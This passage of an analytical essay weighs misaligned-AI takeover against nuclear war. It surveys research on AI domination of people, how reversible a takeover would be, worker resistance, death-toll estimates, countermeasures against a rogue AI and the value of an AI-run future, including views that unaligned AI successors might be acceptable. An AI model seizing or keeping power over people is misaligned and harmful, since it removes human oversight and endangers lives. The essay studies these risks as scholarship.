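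Hanson's point about aliens is a good objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is about as long as the whole future Parfit had in mind. The point about rot is more serious. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an institution can restore its software from a clean copy. That works against accidental damage, but a clean copy of an old system may cope badly with a world that has changed. A ruler could avoid this problem by preventing change, but the result would be stagnation. Otherwise it might slowly become incompetent, as many empires have, and people might get a chance to regain control. They would still have to be numerous and well equipped enough to take that chance before another AI did.

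*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a series of online posts by the researcher Matthew Barnett, argued in 2024 that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Barnett expects misaligned AI systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because trade benefits both sides and violence is risky. Barnett also asks whether there will ever be a moment when values become locked in.

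This is mainly a reason to think takeover less probable, and a later section covers probability, but it also affects how reversible AI power would be. AI systems that own property have a reason to support the laws that protect it, and the same laws could protect people who no longer earn anything from work. But if AI systems earned nearly all the income and eventually ran the courts and the police, people would keep their rights only as long as those systems found the arrangement useful. If nobody could overrule the AI systems, they would have taken over without breaking the law.

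### The power that people would lose

AI systems could become very powerful without making people powerless in every sense. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes power *over* others, the ability to make them do things, from power *to* achieve things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain power to achieve things without others losing. For example, a scientist who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and influential while everyone else becomes healthier.

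AI systems with many different goals would find it useful to have money, energy and technology. That is power to achieve things, so it doesn't follow immediately that people would lose any. Bales describes three ways in which they might:

- *Domination:* AI systems control what people do, without legitimate authority.
- *Incapacitation:* people can no longer build good lives, for example because AI systems have taken the land and energy they need.
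- *Disenfranchisement:* humanity no longer has any influence over how civilization develops.

The extent of the loss depends largely on whether AI systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and huge areas and can always be advanced with more resources. An AI whose goal is only to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute has little reason to take control of the world, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, has a reason to take everything. Bales considers the arguments for expecting such extreme goals speculative and the matter unsettled.

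Of the three losses, disenfranchisement is most relevant to the second premise, and people could suffer it while living well. In one of Bales's examples, they keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. This could happen because the systems care about people a little, or because people still have weapons, perhaps nuclear ones, so destructive that conquering the Earth isn't worth the risk.

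### AI that still needs workers

A takeover would be easiest to reverse if the AI could not survive without people. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep growing if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make chips, build data centres and repair power stations. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

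Estimates of how long AI will need people differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, has a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. They disagree about robots and practical knowledge. Lee argues that robot hands are still crude and that machines wear out, whereas a human body can work for decades. Much of the knowledge in chip factories is also unwritten. If everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production.

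Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many human workers an AI ruler would need. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots, with the AI giving the workers instructions through earpieces. Lee expects it to need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be at each mine and each broken cable.

Until robots can replace them, workers on whom the ruler depends have a chance to reverse the takeover by going on strike or sabotaging equipment. If, for illustration, they had a 3 per cent chance of regaining control each year, the total chance would be 26 per cent over ten years and 78 per cent over fifty. So if Lee is right about robots, a takeover in the near future might well be reversible.

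The AI could lower that chance by paying some people well, punishing others and keeping them from organizing. It could also wait to seize power until it needed fewer workers. Forced labour is most likely in a middle range of ability that Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where AI systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. Even here, Bales thinks trade might suit the AI better than force, because people would fight back and could use other AI systems to do it.

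### Several AI systems with different goals

If several AI systems with different goals held power, people might be able to exploit their rivalries. A weaker AI might offer people land, technology or legal protection in return for help against a stronger one. People would have more bargaining power than under a single AI ruler, especially if some systems still needed human workers.

Such alliances don't always leave the weaker partner free. Spanish invaders conquered the Aztec Empire with the help of many native allies, and those allies and their descendants lived under Spanish rule for three centuries. People who helped one AI defeat another could likewise end up ruled by the AI they helped if they had no way to enforce the deal afterwards.

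The AI systems might also settle their differences without involving people. MacAskill describes how rival countries could make a treaty permanent by building all their military and police AI to obey it, provided that each side could inspect the other's systems. AI rulers could perhaps do the same. If they failed, they might fight, and many people could die without being targeted. Competition could endanger people even in peacetime, because a system that slowed its own growth to spare them might be overtaken by one that didn't.

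Conflicting goals among AIs make any one AI's rule less secure, but they improve humanity's chances only if people keep something that at least one of the AIs wants.

### Attempts that fail

An AI could kill many people while trying to take over and still fail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls a loss of control "bounded" if it is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as possible. A failed takeover would be bounded even if it killed a billion people.

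The long-run effects of a failed AI takeover would be much like those of a war. If the AI had released an engineered disease or wrecked power grids, survivors would need food, skills and energy, but no AI ruler would stop them from rebuilding. They might also be more careful with AI afterwards. But the computers and knowledge needed to build another dangerous system might survive, and another takeover attempt could come before they had recovered.

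Stopping a takeover attempt could also do great damage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures against a hostile AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight it. In principle, one country could use any of them at short notice. A pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground could cause the same breakdown of industry as a nuclear war. It might also fail, since an AI with copies in many countries could survive in any data centre that still had power.

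All three measures also require people to control the equipment, so they are ways to defeat an AI before it takes over. Afterward, people may no longer be able to launch the missiles or switch off the networks.

### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a successful takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people then alive and carry a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Greenblatt describes these figures as speculative and says little effort went into them.

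If the AI had no reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects everyone to die, probably as a side effect of industry spreading over the Earth. Factories on that scale might boil the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might protect them. Its training might leave it with some concern for them, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive.

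Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that the AI has at least this small motive. In roughly a fifth of those cases the motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient, made a mistake, or was racing against others. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that people survive the industrial expansion for this reason. After some adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction from the expansion. AI that actively wants to harm people adds another 4 percentage points, and the fighting and other violence of the takeover add about 5, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

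The result depends heavily on how likely an AI would be to care about people even a little. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought that giving an AI real concern for people would require alignment work to go very well, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. Using that figure in Greenblatt's calculation would make extinction the most likely outcome.

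John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, agrees with parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects either few deaths or almost total extermination. Levin argues that people would resist if the oceans were boiling, so the AI would either lose or have to destroy their ability to resist. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those with at least one death, about half kill everyone on board, and few are violent enough to kill half the passengers without killing the rest.

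Levin's overall forecast gives a 29 per cent chance that advanced AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny group in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Levin then puts expected deaths, given a takeover, at about 89 per cent. That figure fits only if the 63 per cent counts as no takeover at all and the middle group loses about half its people:

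(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

In most of the "few deaths" outcomes in Levin's forecast, people seem to stay in charge. The forecast assigns little or no probability to a nearly bloodless takeover, such as one where people gradually hand over the economy and the police until they have no means of fighting back. The comparison with plane crashes is weaker for that kind of takeover, because nothing sudden has to happen.

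If a takeover did kill everyone, it would also be more final than a war that killed everyone. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop technology during the hundreds of millions of years in which the Earth remains habitable. After a takeover, the AI would probably still be using the planet, which could prevent that.

### Why survivors might stay powerless

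Even 80 million survivors of a nuclear war would be a strong reason to expect recovery, because they could have children, spread out and use whatever they found. After an AI takeover, eight billion survivors could do the same and still have no control over the future. To regain it, they would need to defeat or persuade an AI that had already beaten them when they had armies and governments.

If people survived an AI takeover, that would be weak evidence that they were still free. Greenblatt estimates that sparing everyone would use less than a billionth of an AI's resources, which is why an AI might do it. It could keep the rest and would not need to give people enough power to threaten it. Greenblatt therefore thinks that moderate disagreements about the death toll should hardly change what anybody does about AI.

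The best reason to think survivors might eventually win is how much time they would have. If they had a steady 1 per cent chance per century of overthrowing the AI, their chance of success would be 63 per cent within 10,000 years and nearly 100 per cent within 100,000. To rule permanently, the AI would have to keep reducing that chance, and nobody knows whether it could do so for that long.

But the survivors' odds are unlikely to stay the same, and they would probably fall once the AI expanded into space. MacAskill calculates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and the machines to build new industry. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. A revolt 5,000 years later could free the Earth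 but leave nearly everything else under AI control. Humanity's best chance of a full reversal may therefore come early, before the AI has replaced its human workers and left the planet.

People might also regain control without a fight. An AI could eventually achieve its goals, or its values could change until it decided to step down. MacAskill makes a similar point about human dictators, who could reflect on their values and give up power, though they would have little reason to listen to critics. Drifting values can move in any direction, so this possibility deserves some weight, but an AI that chose to take over would probably have goals for which power remained useful.

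How much such a return would be worth depends on how much came back. Suppose that life under the AI has no value, that people have a 5 per cent chance of regaining everything, and that they have a further 20 per cent chance of regaining only the Earth. If nearly all of the future's value lies beyond the Earth, the permanent-loss fraction of the takeover is about 0.95. If a good future on Earth alone would be worth half as much as a good future everywhere, it is

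1 − 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.85

These probabilities are invented, and the assumption that life under the AI has no value matters more than any of them.

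## How much would be lost in a world run by misaligned AI

The argument's second premise assumes that a world run by misaligned AI would be bad. Some researchers expect such a world to contain almost nothing of value. Others think it could have considerable value, and some fear it could be worse than an empty universe.

### An empty future

Nick Bostrom's best-known example of a misaligned AI is a system that aims to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. In another of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make people happy understands that its programmers meant something different from what they wrote, but it still pursues the goal it has. Greater intelligence would help either system achieve its goal but wouldn't improve the goal itself.

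Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to technologists such as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI killed everyone and replaced humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a future full of strange non-human minds, but they don't expect a takeover to produce one, because the AI might not be conscious and, even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They add that it would use up the resources that other civilizations needed.

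Soares illustrates this with a parable aimed at people who hope that an AI with complicated goals would create something worthwhile. An AI burns the Earth for fuel, seizes other stars, including some with young alien civilizations around them, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform odd dances. No two shows are alike, so they are technically very complex, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has destroyed everyone who did.

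How much would be lost depends largely on whether consciousness is rare among AI systems. Soares's guess, which he calls off-the-cuff, is that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, there is a 90 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious. He reasons that human consciousness looks like an accident of our evolutionary history, and that a system could steer the world very precisely without experiencing anything. If he is wrong, an AI civilization might be strange to us but still contain conscious beings.

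### AI systems whose lives matter

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that such AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans probably both are, even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness through kinds of information processing that AI systems could share with animals. Barnett takes the viewpoint of total utilitarianism, which counts everybody's welfare equally, whatever kind of being they are. If an AI enjoyed making paperclips, its satisfaction would count, just as a person's pleasure in a luxury watch does.

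Barnett also expects AI systems to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable, because they learn largely from human writing. People are not utilitarians themselves, since few want to create happy beings for their own sake and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Whether humans or AIs ran the future, the number of conscious AI workers might depend mainly on whether they were cheaper than unconscious ones. Barnett concludes that aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly neutral for a total utilitarian, though clearly good for people alive today.

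One critic replied that most of the value in the future would come from people who set out to create it, not from by-products of the economy. Suppose such people control 1 per cent of all resources, and deliberate effort does 1,000 times as much good per unit of resources as ordinary production does by accident. Their 1 per cent would then produce about ten times as much value as the other 99 per cent. Barnett's conclusion would hold only if AI systems included similar altruists. He thinks they might, and that AI systems could even be more utilitarian than people, but that is harder to establish than AI consciousness.

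The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a position between these two in 2018. He distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it would do good things with the universe. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still be a terrible ruler. People who trust AI to choose well often think of it as humanity's child, but Christiano found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit.

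Christiano nevertheless thought that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. He would rather give such an AI control of the world than take a 10 per cent risk of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. In one of his thought experiments, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilization much like ours, then give that civilization the real world. It is hard to say why its members would deserve the universe less than we do. Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

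Christiano still wanted people to keep control, because they could study the question and hand over power later, but could not take it back once they had given it up. Barnett rejects a similar argument from a reader because, he says, waiting gives special weight to the values of one species, and the present generation will die and be replaced in any case. Christiano's argument requires only that people might learn something before they make an irreversible choice, not that human values are special. Keeping the option open is worth little, though, if people would use it badly.

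### A future worse than nothing

Researchers who study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, point out that pain evolved in many animals because it guides behaviour. An AI might therefore build huge numbers of robots or software agents that could feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to make them work. Empathy evolved among people who depended on one another, and an AI without rivals might have no use for it, so it could cause enormous suffering through indifference rather than cruelty.

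How bad a world run by misaligned AI would be depends partly on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. If it counts 10 times as much, a future with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be worse than no future.

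A reader of Barnett's essay doubted that very intelligent minds would need pain, since they could foresee what would harm them, but thought fear and stress might still be useful. Human-run futures could also contain a lot of suffering, as factory farms already do. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that a future with humanity could be better or worse than one without it, but lean towards better. The risk of suffering makes AI takeover worse than a human future only if AI rulers would cause more of it. They might, because some people campaign against cruelty to animals, and an indifferent AI's government would have nobody doing the same.

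### What would follow human extinction

The usual argument about extinction assumes that without humans the universe, or at least our part of it, would stay empty. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that it might not. He puts the chance that another species would replace humanity at more than 50 per cent, if most other mammals survived. If no such species appeared, he gives a chance of about 50 per cent that aliens would settle this region. Taking both figures as exactly 50 per cent, the chance that nobody comes is

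0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the successors' civilization would be as good as ours, human extinction destroys only a quarter of the value it would destroy in an otherwise empty universe. This is the source of MacAskill's example of a loss 75 per cent lower than people had assumed.

His first probability has little evidence behind it. One online calculation, made for asteroid impacts, assumes that a species as capable as humans would take 132 million years on average to appear, which is twice the time since the dinosaurs died out. With a billion habitable years left, the chance that none appears would be

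exp(−1,000 ÷ 132) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. But complex animals have existed for roughly 530 million years, and only one species has built a civilization. If the average wait is a billion years and the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million, the chance that none appears is about 61 per cent. As with the Industrial Revolution, a single example fits very different rates.

Estimates for aliens are no firmer, because nobody has yet detected an alien civilization and the figures depend heavily on theory. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* calculates that, if humanity never spread into space, other civilizations would take about 84 per cent of the resources that humanity would have used. In *What Is At Stake?*, Robin Hanson suggests that humans appeared so early in the history of the universe because expanding aliens will fill it within about a billion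 years, after which no new civilization could arise. On that view, humanity's choices affect only the next billion years or so of its descendants' lives, and its influence on the mixture of cultures after they meet the aliens.

### Applying the same rule to AI

MacAskill notes that an AI takeover mainly changes who runs the future, not whether anyone does, since the AI would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who uses his discount to argue that takeover is worse than extinction therefore faces a problem, because the full 75 per cent reduction assumes that other species and aliens would do as well as people. If all civilizations are equally good in expectation, so is the AI's, and a takeover doesn't lower the expected value of the long-run future.

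To treat them consistently, let a human-run future be worth 1, a future run by another species or by aliens be worth s, and an AI-run future be worth a. With MacAskill's illustrative numbers, the permanent-loss fractions are

extinction: 1 − 0.75s

takeover: 1 − a

The takeover formula has no term for later successors because an expanding AI would occupy the planet and the stars that they might have used. Takeover is therefore the greater loss whenever a is less than 0.75s. Apart from the 0.75, all the values in this table are invented:

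| Assumption | s | a | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All civilizations are equally good | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the AI's is worthless | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Successors do half as well as people, AI a quarter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Successors do poorly, and the AI's is worthless | 0.05 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| The AI's contains great suffering | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 |

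(On Greaves's scale, extinction always scores 1, so the takeover in the second row would score 4. The table measures both losses against the value of a human-run future instead.)

In the second row, a takeover that kills nobody reduces the value of the long-run future by four times as much as a war that kills everyone. Parfit ranked such a war as by far the worst of his three outcomes. In an online discussion, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* makes a similar comparison, arguing that people should worry more about rogue AI than about other causes of extinction because rogue AI would also keep aliens out. A reply estimated that preventing such an AI would be about three times as good as preventing extinction, if aliens count as much as people and the AI's future counts for nothing. The ratio shrinks if aliens count for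 less or the AI's future counts for something.

One reason to expect aliens or another species to do better than AI is that evolution gave people their love of fun and learning because these were useful, and it might do the same elsewhere. Soares also thinks that evolved species are more likely to be conscious and to care about one another than AI systems that developers train to be capable. On the other hand, AI systems learn from human books and conversations, which aliens would not have.

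Soares's view is a good test of how much the discount matters because he is so pessimistic about AI. He thinks a typical alien civilization would be better than a misaligned AI's, but he also guesses that the alien civilization would produce orders of magnitude less value than a human one. That puts him near the fourth row, where extinction and takeover are almost equally bad. A modest gap is easier to defend than a fourfold one, which requires being optimistic about aliens and very pessimistic about AI at the same time.

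### Extinction through war

MacAskill's full discount applies to a war only if it kills everyone and spares most other mammals. An engineered disease released during the war might do that, since it could infect only humans. A nuclear winter severe enough to kill people in every refuge would probably wipe out many other large mammals too, and another species might then take much longer to build a civilization, or never build one. Aliens could still settle this region of space, so on MacAskill's figures the discount would shrink from 75 per cent towards 50 per cent.

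The discount also makes little difference to the average great-power war, because so few of these wars would kill everyone. If 1 in 100 did (an invented figure), extinction would add 0.01 to the average permanent-loss fraction without successors, and 0.0025 with them. Both are much smaller than the 0.07 from the earlier illustration, in which one war in five ended industry everywhere. The case for expecting recovery after a war still depends almost entirely on human survivors.

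### Takeover with humans preserved

A takeover that spared humanity would look much better to the people living under it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that chose to keep people around could make their future as good as the resources it gave them allowed. But those resources would be a tiny fraction of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. Even with a whole galaxy, people would lose more than 99.9999999 per cent of the value they could have had, assuming value rises in proportion to resources. The value of the future as a whole would then depend almost entirely on what the AI did with the other galaxies.

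Value might instead level off as a civilization grows. Someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy is worth 80 per cent of the best possible future would put the loss at 0.2 or less, which is below the 0.25 for extinction in the table's first two rows. So the same takeover could be an almost total loss or a smaller loss than extinction, depending on an ethical question that learning more about AI would not settle.

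People would also lose the chance to change their minds about how to use the other galaxies. One commenter in a discussion of Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* thought AI might care about people a little, but still called takeover a serious and irreversible decision, and likely a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

### Takeover by AI with partly human values

Barnett expects AI to absorb human ideas, which makes this kind of takeover plausible, and it could turn out well. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if they converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. An essay in the Forethought newsletter argues that handing power to AI systems that pursue the good would only have to lead to a better future than the one people would otherwise make, which may itself be far from ideal. It also suggests a deal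 in which present human values govern nearby space, while AI systems use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

Those proposals concern AI that pursues the good, and an AI that had picked up only some human values could do much worse. *Better Futures* treats the value of a future as a product of several factors, so a serious failure in one can spoil the rest. Suppose that there are five factors, such as whether anyone is conscious, whether they are happy and whether they are free, and that an AI gets each of them 70 per cent right. The result is worth

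0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about a sixth of the best future. If one factor is zero, the whole future is worth nothing, however well the AI does on the other four.

An AI with partly human values could also make a future worse than nothing. Soares argues that aliens who share some of our concerns are more likely to create things we would love and things we would hate, because they care about the same kinds of experience. An AI that only wants to make paperclips has no particular interest in human minds. But one reader of Christiano's essay thought that an AI that valued preserving the human species but held no other human value would probably be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Such an AI might keep billions of people alive indefinitely without caring whether they were in pain.

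## Values after a nuclear war and the risk of a permanent victor

The earlier estimate of the long-run loss from a great-power nuclear war covered the end of industry but left out damage to values and government. Such damage could ruin humanity's prospects even if population and technology recovered fully. The war might leave survivors with worse values and institutions, or one side might win and impose its values on everyone.

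### Why values might not recover

In a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on catastrophic risks, the researcher Nick Beckstead challenged the view that only extinction would ruin humanity's prospects. He guessed that civilization would probably recover fully from hundreds of millions of deaths. But leaving AI aside, he thought lasting damage was likely enough to make such catastrophes roughly as great a threat to the long-run future as extinction.

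Beckstead's case starts from the claim that the last few centuries have been unusual. Democracy and religious tolerance spread, countries abolished slavery, women gained rights, and violence per person fell to its lowest level in history. Beckstead guessed that there was even less agreement on the causes of this social progress than on those of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody has seen how a modern world responds to a shock this large, either. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began. Beckstead compares humanity to a novice gardener whose sapling has lost 40 per cent of its branches, and who has no good reason to be sure whether it will still reach its full height.

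That is a good argument against certainty, but it does little to establish how big the danger is. Beckstead's conclusion holds even if the danger is small, because wars that kill hundreds of millions are much more probable than wars that kill everyone. If they were fifty times as probable (an invented figure), a permanent-loss fraction of just 0.02 would make them as great a threat to the future as extinction.

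Beckstead also describes how things could go wrong. If the war hit open societies hardest, authoritarian ones would gain relative power, and a culture hostile to openness might come to dominate. A dictatorship might take root while science was stalled, then later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Violence between states might become normal again while weapons kept improving. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on secret biological weapons, and a similar programme with later technology could do far more harm.

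Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill, argues that today's level of democracy is "fairly contingent" and higher than we should expect if history ran again, so a catastrophe that destroyed existing democracies would make a democratic future less likely. MacAskill also expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to moral argument, though he gives no evidence for this. He questions the hope that a catastrophe would at least serve as a warning, pointing out that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and is in some ways worse off because pandemics have become a partisan issue.

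The historical record fits the claim about democracy, because widespread democracy is recent. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* cites data from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, in which every country counts as autocratic before 1849. About half the world's countries are democratic now, though the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago.

Whether it would return depends on why it spread. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud attributed its spread to competitive pressure between nations rather than moral enlightenment. If that is right, survivors who rebuilt an industrial economy with human workers would face the same pressure again. But they might rebuild with AI workers instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, argues that replacing human labour with AI can weaken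 voting and people's other means of influencing a state, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, expects groups that compromise over advanced AI to each get more of what they want, on average, than if they raced to build it first. A catastrophe makes war more likely, and war makes countries more likely to race. Tomasik points out that countries have always developed nuclear weapons because of wars or hostile neighbours. The United States did so during the Second World War, India after its conflict with China, and Pakistan after losing to India in 1971. A frightened postwar government might build AGI for similar reasons, with a huge budget and a high tolerance for risk.

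Tomasik calls a catastrophe a "roll of the dice" on how society develops, and thinks society today has turned out unusually well. He thinks a catastrophe could also have benefits. A common danger can bring enemies together, as when countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War, and a slower economy might give people more time to think about dangerous technology. But he thinks wars more often lead to further wars.

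### Which democracies would survive

The online essay *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) is a reply to Beckstead and MacAskill. In its scenario, a country falling behind in the race for superintelligent AI starts a war that causes a severe nuclear winter and leaves fewer than a billion people alive.

OscarD thinks democracies would do better than average. Warheads would devastate Russia and China as well as the United States and Europe. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and perhaps South Africa would probably suffer least, and they are unusually democratic. OscarD chose these places partly by asking language models, but the famine studies independently support the choice of Australia and New Zealand.

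This is a good answer to the claim that a war would destroy democracies in particular, but it doesn't show that the surviving democracies would stay democratic through years of rationing, with refugees arriving by boat and soldiers guarding the grain. Australia and New Zealand together have only about 30 million people, so most survivors would probably live elsewhere.

To judge whether democracy would reappear if it were lost, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each on how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD concludes that if a few dozen separate societies survived, at least one would probably develop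 some democratic elements.

Four out of 74 is about 5 per cent. If each of 36 isolated societies had that chance, the probability that at least one became democratic would be

1 − (70 ÷ 74)^36 ≈ 0.86

But one democracy is not enough if a dictatorship ends up running the world. If all 36 societies were equally likely to become dominant, the chance of a democracy doing so would be only about 5 per cent. OscarD answers that democracies would probably outgrow their rivals. *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that countries which include many people in government are better at sustaining growth. Tomasik cites the same book but mentions China as a technologically advanced country that isn't a democracy. He thinks technology is more certain to return than democracy, because rivalry forces every state to keep up.

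The count of four origins is weak evidence, as OscarD says. A language model did most of the scoring, and it is often unclear whether one society learned from another. Many of the 74 civilizations had contact with earlier democracies, so they are not independent trials, and excluding them would raise the 5 per cent. Ancient democracies were also very different from modern ones. Athens, for example, kept slaves and gave women no vote. Democracy might have emerged with industry even without the example of Athens. OscarD also expects the memory of democracy to last for decades or centuries in places such as Australia, which makes a complete restart less likely.

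OscarD expects little overall change in values. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by seizing food, but over several years communities that cooperate would probably do better. Some moral progress might be lost, though survivors would still have heard the case against slavery.

OscarD's case for recovery is more detailed, but all three authors are mostly guessing. Even Beckstead and MacAskill do not claim that worse values would last simply because a war had produced them. Values change over generations, for better as well as for worse. The damage would be permanent only if something stopped them from changing, which a victorious dictatorship might do.

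### Would a great-power war have a victor?

A war that caused the worst nuclear winter would leave no victor able to rule the world, because no government could feed its own army. Only a milder or more one-sided war could leave a victor strong enough to do that.

The nuclear balance was most one-sided from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, but even then victory over the Soviet Union was far from certain. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the American stockpile held 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The two sides' conventional forces were roughly equal, and American bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that planners thought they needed about four hundred bombs. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked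 grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. He thought that only a world government with control of atomic weapons could prevent a much worse war later, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. Many writers have since accused him of calling for a preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions that he might have held:

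- The West should attack the Soviet Union.
- The West should threaten to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it will probably accept.
- The West should make the same threat, although the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

Perkins finds that Russell never held the first position and publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. In December 1947 he was still "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". By May 1948 he had privately reached the third. In a letter listed in BRACERS, a catalogue of his correspondence, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war", but that a war would still be worth it. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also reads Russell as proposing a threat meant to prevent war. Blitz contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who wanted to invite the Soviet Union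 into a world government and, if it refused, to start without it and let it join later.

Russell wanted the world government to be democratic, and he would have let the Soviet Union remain socialist. But in a talk in November 1948 he said that the Western alliance must impose itself on the world and keep its unique power "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity". He did not say who would decide when that had happened, so even a victor with good intentions could keep emergency powers for a very long time.

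The American government did not follow Russell's advice, although Perkins notes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks. A reader of the online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. A simpler reason may also be that, judging by the stockpile figures, the attack might not have worked for most of the period. Truman had little room to give the weapon up either. Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* describes how spy scandals in 1945 and 1946 made it even harder for him to argue for international control. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

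No country has such an advantage today. The closest is the American lead over China, which has about a sixth as many usable warheads. But if even a few dozen Chinese missiles survived a first strike, they could destroy the largest American cities. A country that stayed out of the war might gain more from it than any country that fought.

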